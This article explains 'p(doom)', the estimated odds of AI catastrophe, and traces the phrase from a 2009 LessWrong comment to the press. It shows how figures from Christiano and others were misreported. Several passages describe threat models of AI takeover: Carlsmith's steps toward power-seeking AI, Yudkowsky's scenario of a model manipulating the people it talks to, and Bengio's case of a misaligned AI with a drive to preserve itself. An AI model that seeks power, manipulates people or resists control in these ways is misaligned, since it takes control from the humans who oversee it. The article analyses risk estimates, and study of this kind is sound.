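# P(doom): how the odds of AI catastrophe became a stock question, and the arguments over asking it

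## What a p(doom) figure states

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will end in catastrophe for humanity. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) stands for the probability of an event A. The phrase goes back to a 2009 comment on an internet forum. AI researchers, company heads and journalists now exchange such figures in interviews, usually as a bare percentage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists published figures from 0%, for the investor Marc Andreessen, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

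### A degree of belief, not an accident rate

An airline's accident rate is its number of crashes divided by its number of flights, so anyone with the records gets the same answer. Philosophers call this a relative frequency, the share of cases in some group in which a thing happens. Nobody can work one out for AI catastrophe, because no earlier civilisations built the technology and there are no outcomes to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) discusses this as the problem of the single case. A particular presidential election or civil war happens only once, so its frequency can only be 0 or 1, but people naturally think of such events as more or less likely beforehand.

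Humanity's survival so far gives some evidence about the risk of extinction from natural causes. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord says that our species has survived about 2,000 centuries. If the chance of natural extinction had been 1% in each century, the odds of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk is probably below one in 2,000 per century. This record can't be used to estimate the risk from a danger that people are only now creating.

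A p(doom) figure is a subjective probability, or credence, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person believes something. Such numbers are usually defined through betting. A person's credence in an event is 10% if 10 cents is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Doom is awkward to bet on because the winner may be unable to collect, so philosophers ask only what price the person regards as fair, whether or not any money changes hands.

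The prices must be consistent with one another. Suppose someone puts human extinction by 2050 at 10% but extinction by 2100 at only 5%. A bettor could sell that person a ticket on the first for 10 cents, buy one on the second for 5 cents, and keep at least 5 cents whatever happened, since any extinction that pays on the first ticket also pays on the second. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many take it to show that rational credences must obey the laws of probability. Orthodox Bayesians, who treat probability as degree of belief, require little more than obeying those laws and following a rule for revising the numbers when new evidence comes in, so by their standard Andreessen and Yampolskiy could both be rational.

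Discussion doesn't necessarily bring estimates closer together either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records) debated threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey, points to unequal knowledge as one cause. The experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned, though their lack of concern could explain their unfamiliarity, since people who find the danger silly have little reason to read about it. Critics such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash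 Kapoor argue that the numbers have no basis, which is a separate question from what they mean.

### Checking a forecaster

Credences can be tested when there are many of them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) defines a forecaster as well calibrated if, among all the questions given a probability close to *p*, the proportion that turn out "yes" is also close to *p*. For example, it should rain on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. *On Individual Risk* (2014), a paper on the foundations of statistics, treats overall calibration as a minimal "sanity check". Failing it discredits a set of forecasts, but passing proves little, because a forecaster who gave the yearly average chance of rain every day would pass.

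Checking whether someone's probabilities are accurate takes many forecasts. Suppose someone gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each, and none of them happens. That outcome had a 35% chance if 10% was right for every event and a 90% chance if the right figure was 1%, so ten results do little to distinguish the two. If none of a hundred such events happened, the 10% figures would be discredited, because the chance of that result would be under one in 30,000 if they were right.

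A good record on everyday questions doesn't show that someone can forecast rare events. *Pitfalls* gives an example with 100 questions, half about events with a 50% chance and half about events with a 5% chance. The example uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Someone who predicts the rare events perfectly but does no better than a coin flip on the rest scores 0.125. Someone who is clueless about the rare events but moderately good on the rest scores about 0.1, and so looks like the better forecaster.

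Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, got round the shortage of rare events by using invented worlds. They took an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, paused it, asked AI models what would happen next, and then replayed each city 1,000 times from the same moment to count how often each thing occurred. All 24 models rated the rare events too likely. Their average forecasts ran from 5% to 30%, for events that turned up in 1.5% of the replays on average. (Part of this comes from the design. Pick questions because their true probability is low, and any imperfect forecaster will tend to err upwards on them.)

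P(doom) is a forecast about a single event that cannot be repeated. If the date passes without a catastrophe, a person who said 10% had given that outcome a 90% chance and a person who said 50% had given it a 50% chance, so the evidence favours the first by less than two to one. If a catastrophe does happen by then, there may be nobody left to assess the forecasts.

Scoring also requires a definite question, which most p(doom) figures lack. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a calibration test on ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which had listed 100 conjectures in a branch of geometry and estimated its chance of solving each at between 50% and 99%. The researchers threw out three entries because they didn't state clear true-or-false questions, and two more because missing conditions had let the model answer an easier question than the one intended.

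### Outcome, date and condition

A complete p(doom) figure includes the outcome, the date by which it would happen, and the conditions the speaker assumes. Grey and Segerie complain that many experts give no time frame and that "doom" means different things in different estimates.

In most of this literature, the outcome in question is existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That covers human extinction and any other drastic loss of humanity's prospects, as long as the loss is permanent. Grey and Segerie, by contrast, reserve the word "catastrophic" for disasters that strike roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery, and they give the Black Death as an example.

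AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people die. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares humans after such an event to chimpanzees today, which have no say in how the world is run even though no single human institution rules it. A takeover need not be violent, since AI systems could gain much of their power peacefully by supplying goods and services that people want. Carlsmith gives a 95% chance that permanent, unintended disempowerment of this kind would be an existential catastrophe, which allows for the small possibility that the AI systems would go on to make something good of the future.

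The three ideas overlap without coinciding:

| Scenario | Extinction | AI takeover | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize control and everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems hold power permanently; people live on without a say | No | Yes | Very probably |
| Terrorists use AI to design a plague that kills everyone | Yes | No | Yes |
| A dictatorship uses AI to make its rule permanent | No | No | Yes |
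| A war fought with AI kills a tenth of humanity; the survivors rebuild | No | No | No |

Many people would also call the last of these doom. One person could consistently put the chance of extinction at 10%, takeover at 25% and existential catastrophe at 30%, and give any of the three as their p(doom).

A p(doom) figure depends on the period it covers, because risk accumulates over time. Someone who expects a steady 1% chance of catastrophe each year should say about 10% for the next decade, 40% for the next fifty years and 63% for the next hundred.

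Even professional questionnaires can leave part of the question unspecified. A large 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording joins two outcomes and gives no date. Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A version that specified the next 100 years produced a lower mean, 14.4%, as it should, since a catastrophe within a century can't be more likely than one at any time. The audience at a Harvard event answered nearly the same question, with an added parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded", and their mean before the talks began was 50.5%. Because the audience had chosen to be there, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came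 from the extra condition.

### One set of beliefs, several percentages

A p(doom) figure that depends on a condition is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. A fair die has a one in six chance of landing on 1, but given that it lands on an odd number, the chance is one in three. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B.

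Take two people who agree about everything. Both see a 50% chance that AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, will exist by 2100. Both think that if it does, there is a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by the same date. To keep the sum short, both ignore any danger from AI that falls short of AGI. Then:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe | AGI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

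When asked for a p(doom), the first person does this multiplication and says 10%, while the second takes the arrival of AGI for granted and says 20%. A listener would think the second person was twice as worried. People with very different views can also give the same figure. Someone who considers AGI certain but only 10% likely to end in catastrophe will say 10%, and so will someone who gives AGI a 12.5% chance of arriving and an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does.

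In the 2020 interview, Ord gave about a 50% chance that something more intelligent than humanity would appear in the next hundred years, and an 80% chance that we would stay in charge of our future if it did. Ord therefore put the overall chance of losing control of our future at 10%. In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that transformative AI now had a 50% chance of arriving by 2038. The definition had shifted somewhat, to systems able to take over the world and already doubling the pace of science. Still, if the chance is 50% by 2038, it must be higher over a full century. If the chance of losing control once such AI exists remains 20%, the overall figure must rise above 10%, up to a maximum of 20%, even if Ord is no more pessimistic about what AI would do once it arrived.

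Carlsmith cut the question finer, into six steps up to the year 2070, each conditional on the ones before:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that plan and understand their strategic situation (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than ones that will, but that look attractive to use anyway (40%).
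- Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. The same beliefs give 8% assuming that such systems can be built, which is the first step, and 38% assuming the first four steps, by which point the trillion-dollar damage has already happened. All these figures leave out catastrophes in which people use AI against one another, because Carlsmith was asking only about AI systems that seek power for themselves. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Carlsmith said the original estimate had varied between 1% and 10%, depending on mood and on which considerations seemed salient at the time.

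## From a forum comment to the newspapers, 2009 to 2025

### Tim Tyler's complaint

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is by Tim Tyler, a programmer who thought other people's estimates were too high. Tyler used it on 25 May 2009 in a comment on LessWrong, a forum whose regulars, often called rationalists, like to state their beliefs as probabilities. The comment was a reply to "This Failing Earth", a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder and its best-known voice on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky had asked whether, of all the ways Earth's history could have gone, ours is one of the failures, and pointed to North Korea and the financial crisis as possible symptoms. Tyler found this too gloomy and wrote that humanity's position seemed "pretty sweet".

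Tyler then wrote that people had been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years and had always been wrong. Another commenter objected that those failures are weak evidence, because there are now plausible ways for it to happen. Tyler still wondered why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated", and suggested attention-seeking as one reason. The astronomer Martin Rees had mentioned a probability of 0.5 on page 8 of *Our Final Century*, and people had taken notice. "Doom sells," Tyler wrote. Doom here meant the end of the world from any cause. Tyler's comment doesn't single out AI, and Rees's book covers dangers ranging from nuclear war to engineered diseases.

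AI came up the following year, in an argument under a LessWrong post about contrarians. This time Tyler criticized the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a charity that Yudkowsky had co-founded and that by 2010 was working on how to make advanced AI safe. Tyler argued that the institute seemed to raise its money by telling people that doom was near, so one would expect it to exaggerate the danger.

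A defender of the institute replied that its staff could earn five times as much elsewhere, and that holding a belief most people find crazy is a poor way to gain status. Tyler answered that anyone interested in "p(DOOM)" would still do better to get their estimate from another source, citing the principle "follow the money". Readers voted that comment down to a score of minus four. Later in the thread, Tyler argued that the people most convinced of a high p(DOOM) are the most likely to join an organisation trying to reduce it, so its estimates would be biased upward even if everyone there were scrupulously honest and badly paid.

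In these comments, Tyler used P(doom) as the name for an unknown quantity that he thought others were getting wrong. He didn't state a personal figure or ask anyone else for one, and the question "What's your p(doom)?" came later.

### Eleven years with hardly a trace

People in these circles kept giving probabilities of AI catastrophe without using the phrase. In an online argument with the science-fiction writer Greg Egan, Yudkowsky put the odds of badly made AI wiping us out at "easily larger than 10%", and added that if they were under 1%, more realistic dangers should come first. Alexander Kruel ran a series of interviews on AI risk, which the *‘x-risk’ directory*, a reading list on Gwern.net, dates to 2011–2013. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, answered questions on LessWrong and gave a range of roughly 5% to 50%.

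Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which has a table of the chances of existential catastrophe over the next century, may have encouraged the habit of quoting odds. The evidence for this is thin and comes from a comment under Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024). The commenter has "a vague sense" that people adopted Ord's framing and supplied their own numbers, but isn't sure how common this was.

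The next documented use of the phrase itself is from 6 November 2021. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, was debating Yudkowsky in a text chat that MIRI later published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). Shah had asked for a concrete story of how AI leads to extinction. Yudkowsky suggested imagining a much larger version of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, trained on video games, text, images and puzzles. While its makers argue over whether to let it trade stocks, it begins trying to manipulate the people it talks to. Shah could see how this would end in catastrophe if the programmers weren't worried by such an early warning sign, and remarked in parentheses that the point was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)". (A crux is a point on which a disagreement turns.)

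Shah didn't explain the term, and Yudkowsky didn't ask what it meant. Both may already have known it, or it may have been immediately clear to anyone used to writing P(A). Shah used it much as Tyler had, for a quantity that an argument might raise or lower, without giving a number.

There is no record of how the phrase got from Tyler to Shah, if it did. A LessWrong reader who looked for early uses found the 2010 comment and then nothing until 2021, and guessed that Shah had either invented the phrase independently or picked it up in private conversation. The same reader had at first missed the 2009 comment, so there may well be other undiscovered uses in between. The phrase is short enough that two people could easily have invented it separately, especially on a forum full of people who write probabilities that way.

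The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, whose author had long assumed that Yudkowsky coined the phrase, reproduces a thread in which he disowns it. He had spent two decades telling people to stop swapping "AI timelines" (guesses at when advanced AI will arrive) at parties. Just as they seemed to be listening, he says, they "invented 'p(doom)' to trade around instead".

The user Orthonormal answered that Yudkowsky had helped to start it with an April 2022 post known as "Death with Dignity". That post treated humanity's survival as very unlikely and proposed that people work to improve its log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. On this scale, doubling the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 is as big a gain as doubling them from 1:1 to 2:1, so people who expect to lose still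 have something to work for. Yudkowsky objected that the post was about changing the odds and never gave an absolute number. But Orthonormal had claimed only that the post got readers talking in those terms, which it could have done without stating a figure.

The dates don't settle how the habit of asking for p(doom) began. One LessWrong commenter remembers people in the San Francisco Bay Area asking for it before "Death with Dignity" came out, while another writer remembers the phrase first turning up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Both could be right about the people they knew. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* suggests that "Death with Dignity" contributed, but gives more weight to a culture of putting probabilities on everything. Such a culture could account for the habit without any single coinage or essay.

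### How the press introduced it

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, left Google and began warning the public about AI. Journalists could now quote eminent scientists on its dangers, and people in those scientists' circle were already asking one another for their p(doom) to compare how worried they were.

The Australian Broadcasting Corporation covered the question early, in mid-July 2023. ABC News' *AI’s dark in-joke* (2023) reported that AI experts had lately been asking each other "What's your p(doom)?" and called the question both a joke and possibly one of the most important that humanity faces. The article first defines "doom" as a hostile AI "acting beyond human control", but within a couple of sentences the probability covers AI turning on humanity "either of its own volition, or because it's deployed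 against us". An AI deployed as a weapon may still be under human control, so readers estimating their own p(doom) from the article could either include such weapons or leave them out.

The same month, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a p(doom) of about 20% and, unusually, explained part of how he reached it, though most people who later quoted the figure left the explanation out. He saw a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and, if it did, a better than even chance that AI systems or people would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those estimates gives more than 25%, so he must have had some other reason for the lower total.

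In December the phrase reached the American business press. On the 6th Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* published "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". *Fast Company* called p(doom) "AI's latest apocalypse metric" and offered to show readers how to calculate their score. (Wikipedia dates the *Fast Company* article to 12 July 2023, which would put it before the Australian report, but an editor most likely swapped the day and month of 7 December.) The Australian headline had included a joke, but both American articles called p(doom) a "metric", a word that normally implies measurement.

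Andrew Marantz's *O.K., DOOMER*, in The New Yorker of 18 March 2024, treats asking for someone's p(doom) as a local custom. The article visits dinner parties given by Katja Grace, whose organisation AI Impacts ran the big 2023 survey of AI researchers. Guests might start a conversation with "What are your timelines?" or "What's your p(doom)?" At these parties, at least, people were asking both questions, which bears on Yudkowsky's story about p(doom) replacing timelines. Marantz also introduces the accelerationists, who want AI built faster and call the worriers "decels" and "basically terrorists", and a much larger public that has mostly tuned out both sides.

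### A stock question

By then the question had spread beyond AI research. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission until January 2025, put her answer at about 15%. Some of the technology journalists who reported on the question also have published figures, including Roose (5–15%) and Casey Newton (5%). In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its new record label p(doom) Records. An interview show, Doom Debates, now regularly asks its guests the question.

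In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman interviewed Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. The published transcript has a chapter called "p(doom)", in which Fridman put his own figure at about 10% and Pichai argued that a high risk would itself push people to respond. According to King, Fridman apparently uses the phrase for the chance that AI kills us at any point in the future. Listeners who thought he meant this century, or the next ten years, would have taken his 10% as a much more alarming estimate.

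Three months later Axios ran an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, under the headline "Amodei on AI: 'There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly'". The phrase p(doom) appears in the article's web address but not in the quoted sentence. "Really, really badly" could mean extinction, a dictatorship, or something humanity would recover from, and the headline doesn't specify which.

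Figures like these end up in lists. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, keeps a page of them, and Wikipedia has a table that by autumn 2026 held 39 people, from scientists and company heads to the live streamer known as Destiny. The table has a column for the percentage and another for the date. It is a useful index to who has said what, but the percentages are much less alike than they look. Several of the entries, read together with their footnotes, turn out to be answers to quite different questions, and a few are hardly answers at all:

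| Person | Listed figure | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | >0% | Called the risk "big enough to take seriously" |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | >0% | Called it "worth researching really carefully" |
| Holden Karnofsky, former head of the funder Open Philanthropy | 10–90% | Had little sympathy for anyone sure, one way or the other, about an AI takeover if powerful AI arrived soon |
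| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 5–50% | Depends on the definition; counts every scenario where humans doom themselves and AI helps to cause it |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | 50% | Assumes that someone builds superintelligence |
| Grady Booch, software engineer | About 0% | As likely as all the oxygen in the room moving to one corner |

The table lists Altman and Hassabis at "more than 0%", though neither gave a number. That description fits almost anything logically possible, and it would cover Yampolskiy's 99.9% too. The table also makes a 2022 remark by Karnofsky look like a personal estimate with a very wide range. Karnofsky was describing which of other people's opinions seemed overconfident, and explicitly limited the remark to a hypothetical in which transformative AI arrives very soon.

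The table's dates can also mislead, because some of them record when an editor looked up the source, not when the person gave the estimate. Legg's 5–50% is dated May 2025, but he gave it in 2011, before any of today's chatbots existed. Andreessen's 0% is dated June 2024, though it comes from Marantz's *New Yorker* article of that March. An error of a few months does no harm, but Legg's date is off by fourteen years, and someone using the table to see how opinion has changed would count his 2011 view as a recent one.

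This can happen in any list, not just Wikipedia's, because the entries need to be of the same kind, and the easiest way to make them so is to leave out whatever doesn't fit in the column.

### Why it caught on

The phrase surely spread partly because it is short. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. One of his two questions was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The original wording took 35 words, while "What's your p(doom)?" takes three. One LessWrong commenter noted that a phrase like this first has to get through tweets and shouted conversations at house parties.

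The short version leaves out the definition. *Disambiguating Doom*, another LessWrong post, lists the possible meanings. The vagueness probably helps the phrase spread, since the person asking doesn't have to choose a meaning and the person answering seldom asks for one. Two strangers can compare numbers within seconds of meeting, but they may wrongly conclude that they agree.

The question is also hard to dodge. A researcher asked how serious the risk from AI is may say "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change. One LessWrong commenter complains that many cheerful safety researchers turn out, when pressed, to think everyone will probably die. The commenter says that asking for p(doom) usually gets this out of them, even when they begin by saying they dislike the question. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher quoted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, did refuse,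 telling an interviewer that the custom of demanding such figures on the spot makes them seem more important than they are.

A percentage makes a headline more easily than the reasoning behind it does. One writer on LessWrong avoids putting numbers in posts because about half the comments will then be about the number, whatever the post was about. Editors may also have noticed that numbers draw attention, though that is a guess. Percentages, unlike reasons, can also be ranked, which turns a question about machines into one about who is gloomier than whom.

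A rival explanation, also from LessWrong, is that people were already anxious about AI, and P(doom) did well against competing phrases and ideas because it gave them an outlet for that anxiety. On this view, sorting people into tribes by their numbers is one more outlet, not the reason the phrase took off. Tyler had suggested something similar, asking for more study of the social reasons why people believe the end is near, which could operate whatever p(DOOM) really was.

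All of these explanations are conjectures by people watching their own friends and forums, and none of them offered data on how the phrase spread. The phrase was just as short and easy to put in a headline in 2009 as in 2023, yet almost nobody used it for a dozen years, so its wording can't fully explain its spread. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious candidates for what made many more people want to ask the question, whether because they frightened people or because they made the subject newsworthy. The anxiety theory fits that timing better than a theory about catchy wording does, but it is less able to explain why people asked for odds, since frightened people could as easily have asked each other whether they were scared. It is also less able to explain answers from people who weren't worried at all, such as Andreessen's 0% and Booch's joke about the oxygen. Most likely, new AI systems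 made people want to compare their fears, or their lack of them, and a forum whose members had long stated odds already had a phrase for doing so.

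## Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates: several outcomes, one headline

Wikipedia's table gives Paul Christiano's p(doom) as 50%. In 2023 he published estimates for three outcomes, and only one estimate was close to 50%.

Christiano is an AI safety researcher who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT. He ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team until 2021, and by 2023 he was running the non-profit Alignment Research Center.

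In April 2023 Christiano appeared on a cryptocurrency podcast. The episode guide from Bankless (2023) lists "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI" as the first topic after the introduction. He gave "a 10 to 20% chance" of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and "up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level.

### Three outcomes

Some listeners misread these numbers, so on 27 April Christiano posted "My views on 'doom'", in which he answered several versions of the question in one place. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces his wording:

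| Outcome | Period | Probability | Made up of |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an AI takeover" | None given | 22% | 15% for AI systems that humans build; 7% for smarter systems that those AIs build later |
| "most humans die" | Ten years from "powerful AI" | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| "humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up our future" | Ten years from "powerful AI" | 46% | 22% for a takeover; 9% for extinction without one; 15% for other ways, such as "driving ourselves crazy" or a permanent dystopia |

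"Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labour obsolete. The three percentages overlap, so their sum, 88%, is far too high. The 46% includes every takeover, and a takeover that kills most people counts in all three rows. The chance of a takeover or mass death is 22% + 20% − 11% = 31%, where the 11% is the chance of both. The remaining 15% of the 46% is the chance that humanity ruins its future in some other way.

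By these figures, most people survive in about half of takeovers, and takeovers make up slightly less than half of the 46%. One LessWrong reader, who had thought Christiano's overall figure was closer to 20% than to 50%, asked what to call the larger number, since most of it didn't seem to be "from AI".

The categories are rough. "Most humans die" meant that more than half die, yet the 9% in that row reappears in the next row as extinction, and Christiano admitted to a reader that he had been imprecise. He also asked people to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures", because he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his job, and he advised against deferring even to that. The difference between 20% and 22% is therefore meaningless. The 46% does differ meaningfully from the 20%, because it includes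 everything in the 20% and a good deal more.

### Two headlines from one interview

On 3 May, six days after the post, two publications ran stories based on the podcast. The Independent published Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* (2023), and Fortune published Bove's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023), whose headline also specified a takeover and many or most humans dead. Anyone comparing the headlines could have concluded that two researchers disagreed.

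The Independent's number was sound, since Christiano had said "50-50" and "doom", and 46% rounds to 50%. But the headline left out his condition that human-level AI already exists. Cuthbertson restored it a few paragraphs down, writing that the 50-50 chance applies once AI matches human abilities. A reader who saw only the headline, and who thought such AI had an even chance of ever arriving, would have thought Christiano put the chance of doom after its arrival about twice as high as he did.

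The article also changed the outcome being estimated. Cuthbertson wrote that Christiano saw a significant chance of "the destruction of humanity", and gave the 50-50 figure without the 10–20% one. Christiano put the chance that most people die at 20%. The rest of the 46% covers futures in which most people survive but AI systems hold power, a dictatorship has become permanent, or humanity has made some other irreversible mistake. Bove quoted both figures in Fortune, so readers could see that doom and mass death weren't the same thing, although the article didn't explain the difference.

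Earlier accounts had used the lower number. David Hoffman of Bankless announced the episode in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, where he cited the 10–20% and called it the chance of a catastrophic outcome for the human race. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, a March 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also listed Christiano at 10–20%. To someone following such lists, his p(doom) would have seemed to more than double between March and May, even though he gave both figures in the same conversation.

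The 50% figure stayed in circulation. In April 2024 the US government made Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, and Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* carried an Ars Technica report that introduced him as known for predicting a 50% chance that AI development could end in "doom". The condition was now missing from the text as well as the headline. Wikipedia's table also lists 50%, dated to the day of the Independent's article. A footnote gives the other two estimates and warns that they partly overlap, but it describes the 20% as the chance of human extinction, whereas Christiano had written "most humans die".

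### What the footnotes contain

Other footnotes in the table show the same problem. These five entries share a column:

| Person | Listed figure | Outcome | Period | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "15", founder of the website 15.ai | Under 1% | Human extinction | By 2100 | People will intervene as AI advances |
| Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta | Under 0.01% | Less likely than an asteroid "wiping us out" | None given | None given |
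| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years from 2026 | None given |
| Christiano | 50% | Irreversible damage to humanity's future | Ten years from powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% or more | Not specified in the footnote | Next 100 years | None given |

Hubinger and 15 clearly disagree. Extinction by 2036 would also be extinction by 2100, so nobody could consistently put the chance of extinction above 10% by 2036 and below 1% by 2100. Hubinger's figure of over 10% and Christiano's 50% are further apart in the column, but one person could hold both views.

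News stories also mix estimates of different outcomes. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. It then listed a 10–20% estimate for human extinction next to Dario Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly".

For some entries, reading the original exchange makes a bigger difference. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects several. Shane Legg's 5–50% answered a question about extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI, and he added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Jan Leike, a safety researcher now at Anthropic, is listed at 10–90%, but the interviewer had first offered that range as a personal guess, and Leike said he would probably give the same one. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability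 AI, gave his 50% for "an undefined time period". The supplement also includes 20% from Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, who was asked about her own chance of dying from AI before 2100.

A footnote in the supplement objects to any single p(doom) because the number hides what a person expects society to do. One person may think catastrophe is likely because the world can't prevent it, and another because the world could prevent it but won't. If everyone mistakes the second belief for the first, they may give up on preventing a disaster they could have avoided. Christiano's 15% for takeover by human-built systems also depends on what people do. He told a LessWrong reader that it would rise to about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid takeover, though he warned that "no effort" was hard to define.

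### How Bengio might have reached 20%

Yoshua Bengio's footnote comes closest to showing how someone got from beliefs to a figure. He gives even odds of human-level AI within a decade, and better than even odds that AI systems or people would then turn it against humanity. Those odds multiply to more than 25%, but his total is 20%, so the calculation needs a further step.

Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, proposed a calculation that has one. He asked experts to give probabilities for four statements, all on the assumption that society makes no relevant change to its regulations:

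- A: within ten years, we will know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company could afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong drive to preserve itself.
- D: even if A happens and then B or C does, existing defences will protect us.

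The risk is then approximately:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. The last term is the chance that the defences fail. If Bengio put A at 50% and the chance of B or C at 60%, a one in three chance that the defences hold would bring the total to exactly 20%. For the same total, the chance that the defences hold would have to be about 20% if B or C were barely more likely than not, and 60% if one of them were certain.

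This is a reconstruction, because Bengio published no values for the four statements and may have reached 20% some other way. If he did use this method, he assumed that governments would do nothing new and counted only AI that arrives within ten years. He may also have included outcomes that nobody on the extinction side of the table counts, since he classes severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic even if few people die.

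### Agreeing on the odds and disagreeing about doom

A longer label would fix most of these entries, but it wouldn't settle a disagreement between two people who expect the same outcomes and differ over which ones count as doom.

Nathan Barnard made this complaint in the LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)*. A p(doom) can include both a future in which AI kills everyone and one in which everyone ever born has a very good life, but humanity misses out on 99.99% of the value it could have had, perhaps because it doesn't spread beyond a small part of the universe. Total utilitarians, who judge a future by adding up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, would count both as enormous losses. Someone who sees no tragedy in possible people never being born might consider the second future a success, and worry more about permanent totalitarian rule. Barnard points out that preventing the two futures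 may take quite different work.

Three people who accept all of Christiano's estimates could still give different figures for P(doom), depending on which outcomes they count. Someone who counts only futures in which most humans die would say 20%. Adding the takeovers that most people survive raises the figure to 31%, and including every irreversible mistake raises it to 46%. No experiment or new AI system could show which figure is right, because the three people already agree about how likely each outcome is.

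People draw the line in these different places. One reader replied to Barnard that it would be "maybe not so bad" if conscious machines replaced us and carried a rich culture into the universe, since everyone alive now will die eventually. Barnard agreed that the distinction mattered, but would value such a future only if the machines had good lives. According to *Levels of Doom*, another LessWrong post, many people already feel that they have little power and are doing fine, so a world run by AI systems doesn't seem doomed to them. Joseph Carlsmith's calculation of the risk from power-seeking AI includes an implicit judgment of this kind in its last step, the 95% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. That number combines a forecast of how AI systems would behave with an opinion about what makes a future good.

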